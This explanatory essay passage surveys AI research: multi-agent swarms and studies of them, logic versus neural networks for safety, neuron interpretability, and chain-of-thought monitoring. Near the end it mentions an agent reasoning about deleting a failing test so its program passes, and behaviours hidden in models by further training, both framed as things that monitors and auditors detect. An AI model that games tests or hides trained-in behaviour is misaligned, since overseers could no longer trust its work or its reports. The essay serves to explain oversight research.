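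Even highly skilled neural networks can fail in situations unlike those they trained on. Sublime notes that AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II, could not play on maps it had not trained on, though human beginners can. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by steering the game into an unusual circular position, even though amateurs could easily beat the new program. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but by 2024 researchers had found new attacks that usually worked.

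Language models have had trouble with altered puzzles. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for a small model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, the strongest they tested. The problem was already much less severe in better models, and the best models of 2026 are far stronger than o1-preview.

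Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) became the best-known experiment of this kind. It gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi with more and more disks, and their accuracy fell to zero after about eight or ten. Marcus took this as proof that they had not learned a general solution. But ten disks require 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete all of them only 36 percent of the time. Apple's tests also included river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that a Spanish team disagreed with Apple about why the models tended to stop early, and thought they had learned to give up when stuck. The team did confirm that the models of 2025 struggled with larger towers. A current model with access to a computer can write a short program that solves the Tower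 of Hanoi for any number of disks. Marcus would call that a hybrid, although the model wrote the symbolic part itself.

One of McCarthy's complaints about expert systems was that they gave no sign of having reached their limits, and there has been some progress on this problem. The Decoder reports that a Stanford mathematician repeatedly sent the same unsolved problem to OpenAI's models and got wrong answers for about a year. In July 2025 a new model still could not solve it, but its response acknowledged this. The same model answered "no answer" to the hardest Olympiad problem of that year instead of making up a proof.

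Neural networks' abilities are still very uneven. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers gave leading AI agents questions from two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to search the literature, run experiments and write up their results. The original researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents were bad at judging what was worth publishing, abandoning approaches that weren't working and following instructions. Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew which papers the agents had written, and newer models have come out since. Still, only weeks after this failure, other models solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

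## Swarms of language-model agents

A group of about 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about fluid motion. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. These agents were all copies of OpenAI's latest internal model. People call such groups swarms, but the name alone is not a reason to count their successes in favour of the ideas behind ant algorithms.

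Groups of language-model agents resemble animal swarms fairly loosely. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that animal swarms usually have no leader. Their members behave simply and react mainly to their neighbours. A language-model agent can write a program or prove a theorem by itself. It can also send a message in plain English to any other agent in its group, and many groups have a leader. Because each agent is capable on its own, these groups give little support to Kelly's line about dumb parts yielding smart results.

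Shared workspaces are the closest thing swarms of language-model agents have to an ant trail. *The Gemma Challenge and the Case for Agent Collabs* (Patiño, Tunstall and colleagues) describes how more than 100 agents and people used a central store as their workspace while they spent six days making Google's model Gemma 4 run five times faster. Leaving a result there for others to find is a kind of stigmergy. Unlike a scent trail, which can only vary in strength, a file can contain a working program and an explanation of it.

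Developers use several agents mainly because the agents can work at the same time and because each has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. But agents have to share their findings through messages or files, which leave out most of the reasoning behind them.

### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of organising a team of agents. Suppose the task is to judge how a merger would affect a company.

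- **Independent:** each agent works on the question alone, and a program joins their reports together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an agent called the orchestrator gives one agent the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations. It checks what they send back and writes the answer.
- **Decentralised:** every agent reads the others' findings, and they debate for several rounds until they agree.
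- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

Debate among all agents becomes impractical as a group grows. An orchestrator with n workers needs n lines of communication, but n agents that all talk to each other need n(n − 1)/2. When n is 4, the orchestrator needs 4 lines and the debate needs 6. When n is 10,000, the orchestrator needs 10,000 and the debate needs almost 50 million.

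Yubin Kim and colleagues tested the four arrangements and a single agent on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made 260 combinations. The tools, the prompts and the total amount of reasoning were the same for a team as for a single agent, so each member of a team could do less thinking. The averages were as follows:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns of reasoning per task | Error factor |
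|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Teams that communicated did about as well as one agent on average, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a single agent solved 34.9 percent of the tasks and a centralised team solved 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the video game Minecraft, a single agent solved 56.8 percent and an independent team solved 17.0 percent, a relative loss of 70 percent.

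A likely reason appears in the agents' logs. To make a wall out of a rock called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the first two jobs took almost no work. Each step also depended on the one before, so the agents couldn't work in parallel. In financial analysis, by contrast, separate agents can read the news and the filings, and a single agent tended to run out of turns before it had looked widely enough.

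The error factor of 17.2 is an estimate, made from the logs, of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.18, from 53.4 percent for one agent to 63.0 percent for an independent team. The error factor also did not significantly predict performance after the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements. Central checking did reduce some kinds of mistake. Agents lost track of an earlier fact in 24.1 percent of cases in independent teams, compared with 8.3 percent in centralised teams.

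### The 45 percent threshold

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45 percent of the tasks. It comes from an equation fitted to all 260 combinations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × (the single agent's score)

Here the score is in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at a score of 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 percent.

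This threshold is much less precise than it sounds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that number alone within the interval would move the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Not all six sets of tasks fit the rule, either. A single agent solved 62.9 percent of a set of office tasks, yet decentralised teams did slightly better. It solved only 34.4 percent of a set of command-line tasks, yet centralised teams did a fifth worse.

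Results from the same set of tasks are also not independent, and when the researchers corrected for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer significant. A different term remained significant, but it only means that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does better.

The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further comparisons, each based on 20 tasks. Yang and Shi (2026) doubted this result in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They calculated that a test this small would reach 15 out of 16 only about 4 percent of the time even if teams did help less as single agents improved, and about 1 percent of the time if there was no such effect. The result was unlikely in either case, but it favours the rule.

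They also pointed out that chance can distort comparisons of this kind. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the team scores 50 percent in a short test. If the single agent happens to score 60 percent, the team appears to lose 10 points, and if it happens to score 40 percent, the team appears to gain 10. Higher single-agent scores will then be associated with apparent losses from teamwork, even though teamwork makes no difference.

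### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi tried the rule on customer service, where the agent has to talk to someone while it works. A language model played customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company in about 7,950 conversations. Either one agent handled the whole job or a team of three divided it. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the company's database, and a third advised on company policy. The team could write about four times as much as a single agent typically did.

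The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 main comparisons and about equally well in the other. Across the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, it trailed by a weighted average of 28 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the threshold clearly predicted a gain, the team trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, it at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the cost. The team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the main way it was expected to help, and it often ran out of budget or did nothing.

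However, the team of agents had a serious design fault. The orchestrator had no access to the definitions of the database tools, so some of its orders named tools that did not exist. Yang and Shi had decided in advance that the database agent should carry out at least 90 percent of its orders exactly as written, but it carried out only 25 percent. A fix raised the figure to 72 percent in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment with it, and they reported this as a departure from their plan.

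The experiment is therefore good evidence against this particular team but much weaker evidence against teams in general. Such results can also depend heavily on which simulated customer is used. In the one comparison that ended in a tie, switching customers gave the team a 10-point advantage.

Both studies used models that their developers had probably not trained to work in teams, and Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents at once. Their largest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and are much weaker than the model used for the proof about fluid motion.

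### Training models to cooperate

In June 2025 Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because they worked alone and had no civilisation to draw on. According to his later explanations, collected by the newsletter Understanding AI, earlier reasoning models had learned to think by themselves, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains its models partly in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this very difficult to train but did not explain how OpenAI managed it.

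Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, published a method of their own. A team consists of copies of one small model, with no leader and no roles. Each agent decides for itself when to send a message, whom to send it to, and when to read what the others have sent. If any agent finds the right answer, every agent receives the same reward:

1 − 0.25 × (the share of its token allowance that the team used)

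Eight teams of agents attempt each problem. A team that succeeds using 40 percent of its allowance of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes) scores 0.9, and a team that fails scores 0. Training then makes agents more likely to repeat what they did in the teams that scored above average.

In one task, each of four agents received a private number, and one of them had to submit all four in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so the individually rewarded agents increasingly waited for their teammates to go first, and many never sent anything. About 80 percent of the teams with a shared reward settled on the efficient solution, in which each agent sends its number to everyone once.

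This task gets harder as the team grows. If each message has a 95 percent chance of arriving and being recorded correctly, a given agent in a team of four gets all three numbers it needs 86 percent of the time. In a team of sixteen, it gets all fifteen only 46 percent of the time. With eight agents, twice as many as they had trained with, the trained teams still did far better than the alternatives, but every method struggled with sixteen.

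The second task was a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which was the exit. Any agent could succeed alone, so the fair comparison is with a group of agents that never communicate. For example, if each of four such agents independently has a 30 percent chance of finding the exit, at least one will find it 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent of the time. Agents that communicated overlapped much less in the rooms they explored, and six of them succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six that had trained alone. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six separate ones.

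Agents that didn't exchange messages did badly because they all saw the doors in the same order and tended to try the first one, so the whole team often went the same way. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and will duplicate each other's work unless something makes them divide it.

Jha and colleagues showed that a team can learn its own organisation without anyone specifying it. This is closer to what swarm researchers hoped for than a team with an orchestrator is, although the agents learned through ordinary neural-network training with one central reward. The evidence is limited to two artificial tasks, very small models and one training run for each version. In the maze, the teams had no significant advantage over separate agents unless they first learned from demonstrations.

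### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the largest success of this kind. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Agents could send messages only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, staff asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

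A group of nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. This persuaded the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new solution to read. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they replaced the model with a better version. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the start. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

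Unlike an ant colony, this hybrid arrangement had people at the top. The agents also worked mostly alone. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. The token total was some 27 million times the 4,800 that Kim and colleagues allowed per attempt at a task. Their finding that large teams leave each member too few tokens to think with applies to a fixed budget, which OpenAI did not have.

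Nobody knows how much the number of agents mattered. Brown said he had no evidence that 10,000 were necessary and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because running so many agents is so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". Brown is in charge of explaining the multi-agent work and has no obvious reason to play it down, so his statement is fairly good evidence that the swarm was not the main cause of the success.

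### Patchwork AGI

Some researchers expect general intelligence itself to come from groups of agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They suggest that it may first appear in a network of agents none of which has it alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each agent has different skills and tools, and is surprisingly bad at some things.
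2. Agents can pass a task to whichever other agent does it best, or split it up if none can do it.
3. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will keep buying cheaper, specialised ones.
4. Standard protocols let these agents find each other and exchange work.
5. So the network as a whole may come to do everything people can, even though no agent in it can.

For example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trend, and an orchestrator combines the results. Together they can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* describes the mind in much the same way.

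Tomašev and colleagues think such a system could emerge unnoticed, because developers test models one at a time. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems their members cannot, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would still count a network that hired people for narrow jobs, as long as its agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

The economic premise is plausible, since companies do choose cheaper models for easy work. The premise about complementary skills has weakened. The large swarms of 2026 are mostly copies of one very capable model, so they share the same weaknesses. A single leading model can now do every job in the financial report example. If the most capable models keep improving at everything, one of them may become generally intelligent before any patchwork does.

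A little direct evidence also comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested 13 teams of mixed models on a web-search task. Mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams without one did 2 points better. But these models differed mainly in strength, whereas the hypothesis concerns agents with different tools and specialities, which might gain more from working together.

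### Intelligence as something social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been a property of groups, and that the idea of one enormous artificial mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

Their case is mostly historical. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy created institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the whole system's role in the economy. They conclude that each great leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain, and they expect AI to follow the same path, with billions of people and even more agents forming something that grows like a city.

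This account explains well why human civilisation knows more than any person does, but it is less convincing as a forecast about AI. People need groups partly because they die, forget, and can read only a tiny fraction of what others write. A language model learns from a large part of that writing during training, so one network already contains much of what used to require a society. Evans and colleagues make nearly the same point when they describe such models as compressed human communication. The history also leaves out the importance of individual brains, since no group of chimpanzees, however large, has produced a bureaucracy.

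### Societies of thought

Evans and Agüera y Arcas had also worked on an experiment that seems to find a group inside a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to four ordinary language models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They then used another language model to search the text for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering a question, switching to another point of view, or objecting to an earlier step.

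DeepSeek-R1's output contained questions followed by answers more often than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, by about 34 percentage points after adjusting for text length. It also contained changes of perspective more often, by 21 points. On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 produced an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 went straight on to a wrong answer. The ordinary models rarely produced this kind of internal dialogue, whatever their size.

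To test whether the conversation helped, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They then added this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent with the pattern added, and dropped to 23.8 percent when the researchers subtracted it instead.

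In another experiment, a small model received rewards only for correct answers in the right format. As it improved, its output contained more questioning and contradiction of its own statements. Models that had first studied written dialogues learned faster than models that had studied the same solutions as monologues. After 150 steps of training, one model scored 40 percent if it had studied dialogues and 18 percent if it had studied monologues.

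Text that reads like an argument does seem to help these models reason, but it is less clear that the benefit comes from the social part. Adding the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, which a person can do alone by saying "wait, that's wrong" and trying again. Other conversational patterns, chosen at random, raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than non-conversational patterns did.

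A simulated dialogue is not a swarm in the way that ants or OpenAI's agents are, because one network writes every voice. Each voice has access to everything the others have written, and only one can "speak" at a time, so they have no private information to share and do no work in parallel. Junsol Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether the text is a real discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Their results may even favour building single agents, since one model can apparently get some of the benefits of debate without coordinating a team.

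### Speed, breadth and harder problems

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that a model gives better answers if it reasons for longer, so developers could improve results by using more computing power. According to Understanding AI, some OpenAI researchers see swarms as a similar new scaling law. In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, however, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents brings some of the most steeply diminishing returns in AI. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because adding agents could mean finishing sooner, searching more widely, or solving problems that one agent could never solve.

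There is strong evidence that adding agents speeds up work. Understanding AI describes a chart from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 in which 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much agents get in each other's way. In the usual form of the economists' model he used, n agents do the work of n^λ separate ones. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, much like human teams. Ten agents would then work 3 to 5 times as fast as one, and 10,000 would work 100 to 630 times as fast. If this applied to the Navier–Stokes proof, one agent would have needed between one and six years. This is a rough illustration, since Ord made his estimate for a different language model and one agent might never have found the proof.

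More agents also cover more of a task if it divides into separate parts, which is why teams did well at financial analysis and in the maze. This benefit ends once the team has searched everything worth searching, and it was absent in tasks like building a diorite wall.

The main dispute is whether more agents can solve harder problems. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain, so going from 10 agents to 100 helps as much as going from 1 to 10. Anthropic's results look worse than that, because the step from one agent to ten brought a much larger gain than later steps did. Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This comparison is weaker evidence, because researchers may have used the tokens for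 other things or for more ambitious experiments.

Some of the flattening is arithmetic. If each agent has an independent 30 percent chance of solving a problem, 16 agents will solve it 99.7 percent of the time, and the next thousand can add at most 0.3 points. Because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, the best test of a larger swarm is a problem that single agents rarely solve. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance, at least one of 10,000 independent agents will succeed 63 percent of the time. A swarm can therefore solve much harder problems than one agent can, provided that a proof checker such as Lean can pick out the right answer from thousands of wrong ones. But if each agent's chance is zero because the problem requires an idea the model cannot produce, more copies will not help unless the agents can build on each other's partial results.

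Understanding AI reports that in September 2026 researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher on certain tests than single agents with plenty of time and resources, and that the single agent failed one task completely. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. These are only a few examples, but results like these would support a real scaling law.

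The answer matters most for AI research itself. Some forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume that twice as many AI researchers would produce twice as many papers. In one that Naam cites, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Ord's estimate implies a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 times, and Naam expects even less where progress depends on new ideas. Brown does not expect a hundredfold speed-up soon, but has not ruled out a threefold one. Even if swarms only save time, a company that finishes its experiments three times as fast will have a better model sooner, and its next swarm will consist of copies of that model.

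## Whether logic-based systems would be safer than neural networks

The last premise of the case against logic was that the choice of route bears on safety. Many people who worry about AI safety accept this but take it as a point in favour of logic. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Testing alone cannot establish that a powerful system is safe.
2. People can read the rules of a logic-based system and prove what follows from them.
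3. They can do neither with the weights of a large neural network.
4. So the success of neural networks has made AI harder to make safe.

Suppose a bank's program decides on loans from the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sets of answers, and testing them all at a million a day would take about 3,000 years.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) also uses a bank as its example. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that its program has no access to anyone's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series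 of simple questions, or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it penalises people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Decision trees and Bayesian networks can also learn from data, so the example supports transparency more than it supports logic.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for logic more directly in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Logical statements have precise meanings, so people can check them for contradictions and sometimes use formal verification to prove that a system meets a formal specification. Engineers had already done this for parts of flight controls, railway controls and pacemakers, and even for a swarm of robots. Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods, though he noted that the most powerful methods tended to be the least transparent. He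 presented all this as a common view, and he wasn't sure that 100,000 rules would be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes, since people can at least query the network for the probability of any given statement.

Few people expected developers to choose their methods for safety. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one speaker thought the fastest route to general intelligence was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and was right about the machine learning. Such a kluge is very different from what someone would design for safety from the beginning.

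### Four properties that can come apart

The argument from transparency runs together at least four things that people might want from a system:

- readable parts, so that a person can tell what each one does;
- predictable behaviour, so that a person can say in advance what the system will do;
- a provable guarantee that it always satisfies some precise statement;
- correct goals, so that what it works towards is what people actually want.

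A program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its rules are easy to read. Langton's ant, a toy program, has only two rules. The ant starts on an endless grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps it leaves a shapeless mess, and then it begins a repeating cycle of 104 steps that builds a straight diagonal road for as long as the program runs. People discovered this road by running the program.

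A large rule base is much harder to check. Two million statements make about 2 trillion pairs, and someone who checked one pair a second for unwanted consequences would need more than 60,000 years for the pairs alone. The problem would remain even if every statement were in plain English, since the rule about bronze that produced Cyc's melted statue was easy to read.

We can also predict where a system will end up without predicting what it will do on the way. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the builders of Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, because they would have had to be as good at chess as it was. The builders were still justified in expecting the moves to lead towards a win.

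Proof does not require readable parts either. The simple unit described earlier has 10,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a threshold of 1. If its total for some photograph is 0 and no pixel changes by more than 0.005, the total can rise by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5, so no such change can turn the unit on. This proof holds even if nobody knows what the unit detects. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved more useful properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with about 300 units. So the third step of the argument is false for small networks, though nobody knows how to prove anything comparably useful about the behaviour of a whole language model.

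A proof guarantees only the property it states, which may not be enough to make a system safe or useful. An engineer could prove that a lift never moves with its doors open, but a lift that never moves at all would also satisfy this. Similarly, the cholera patient would still have died even if someone had proved that MYCIN always recommends a drug that kills the bacteria.

A system can have good goals even if people can't understand its inner workings. Muehlhauser describes the human brain as mostly a black box, yet people trust surgeons based on their training, their past results and a general knowledge of what people are like. Only the first two have any close equivalent for AI.

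Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that correct goals would matter most for a generally intelligent system. A toaster contains no representation of its purpose, so it may set fire to a cloth put inside it. Its designers can deal with this by considering what people put in toasters. A generally intelligent system would work in thousands of situations its designers never imagined, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do instead. Logic looks attractive here because a program like McCarthy's advice taker stores its goal as a line that anyone can read, such as want(at(I, airport)).

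### What the names of symbols hide

Whether that line reveals the program's goal depends on what its symbols mean. In a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky complained about "suggestively named LISP tokens" (LISP is a programming language popular in logic-based AI). His renaming test for Cyc rested on the same idea. A program that derives "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" works just as well if the names become G1, G2 and G3, because nothing in it distinguishes Socrates from any other object. The programmer connected the symbols to the world, but that connection isn't in the program.

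Yudkowsky concluded that a neural network was, if anything, "more analyzable" than a logic-based system, because it does more of the real cognitive work on a chip, where he could look at it.

His complaint matters for safety. Suppose a program has a rule to reject any action that harms a person, and fifty other statements that determine when an action counts as harming someone. If none of the fifty covers slow poisons, the program will allow them. An auditor who reads the main rule will probably understand "harms" in its full English sense, without noticing that the program defines it only by those fifty statements. In 1976 McDermott had recommended giving such symbols names like G0034, so that programmers would not fool themselves.

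Readable rules are still useful, and Yudkowsky's argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. The auditor can look up the fifty statements, notice that poison is missing and add it. When the program makes a mistake, the chain of inference also shows which statement caused it. A network's whole computation is on the chip, but that helps only if somebody can understand it, and in 2008 nobody could do this for a large network. Whether the network is easier to analyse therefore depends on how well people can interpret its units.

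### Reading individual neurons

Interpretability researchers originally hoped to find a neuron for each concept, such as one for cats, but many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons make 499,500 such pairs, so a network could store many concepts this way, but no single neuron would mean much.

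Researchers therefore trained second networks to separate the combinations into "features". The method worked well on a very small model in 2023. By 2025 researchers were much less optimistic, because different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature thought to represent "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text unrelated to religion.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the detour had been largely unnecessary. He revisited a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. He had helped make it famous as an example of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it simply detects V shapes, which both have. Neurons in language models also branch out into related subjects as they learn. One that first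 responded to the letters "iy" later responded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much attention one pays to weak activity. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

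Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure and the 90 percent figure are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, have one main meaning. With a sample that size, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 4 points. The bigger uncertainty is how loosely to define a single meaning.

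One way around that question is to test whether a description of a neuron predicts what it does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe them in ordinary language. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from the description, which undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the neurons contribute to the network. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do mix unrelated things.

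Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one of the Gospels, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as connectionists had always said, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person can still read them.

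Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features that second networks extract, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats superposition as a major obstacle to reading a network's weights like a program. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find superposition in the numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. If so, neurons could be quite readable even if the connections between them were hard to read.

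Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He doubts that understanding some of what each neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks.

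Even on optimistic estimates, people would often fail to understand every neuron involved in a piece of a neural network's reasoning. If the reasoning uses 20 neurons and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being understood, the chance that people understand all 20 is only 12 percent. At 97 percent per neuron, it is 54 percent. Understanding each neuron separately still wouldn't be enough to know what they do together.

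A rule base of two million statements has the same problem. If Cammarata is right, the parts of neural networks are becoming readable, as only logic's were supposed to be, and people are finding that they can read the parts and still understand little about how the whole behaves. Neurons do have one advantage over named symbols, because researchers have to work out a neuron's description from what it does and can then test it, whereas a programmer can call a symbol anything.

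Partial understanding of a neural network is already of some use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge and leave it in the network. Looking inside the network can help reveal this, while testing it only by asking questions could easily miss it.

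### Reading what a model writes

In practice, developers in 2026 oversee models more by reading their text than by inspecting their neurons. Before a reasoning model acts, a second model can read its chain of thought. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might write in its chain of thought that it could delete the failing test, and the monitor can stop it before it does. A monitor that saw only the deletion might mistake it for routine tidying.

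The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The reasoning that neural networks write out has been an unusually good source of such evidence, and is similar to the chain of inference that Cyc could show to explain an answer.

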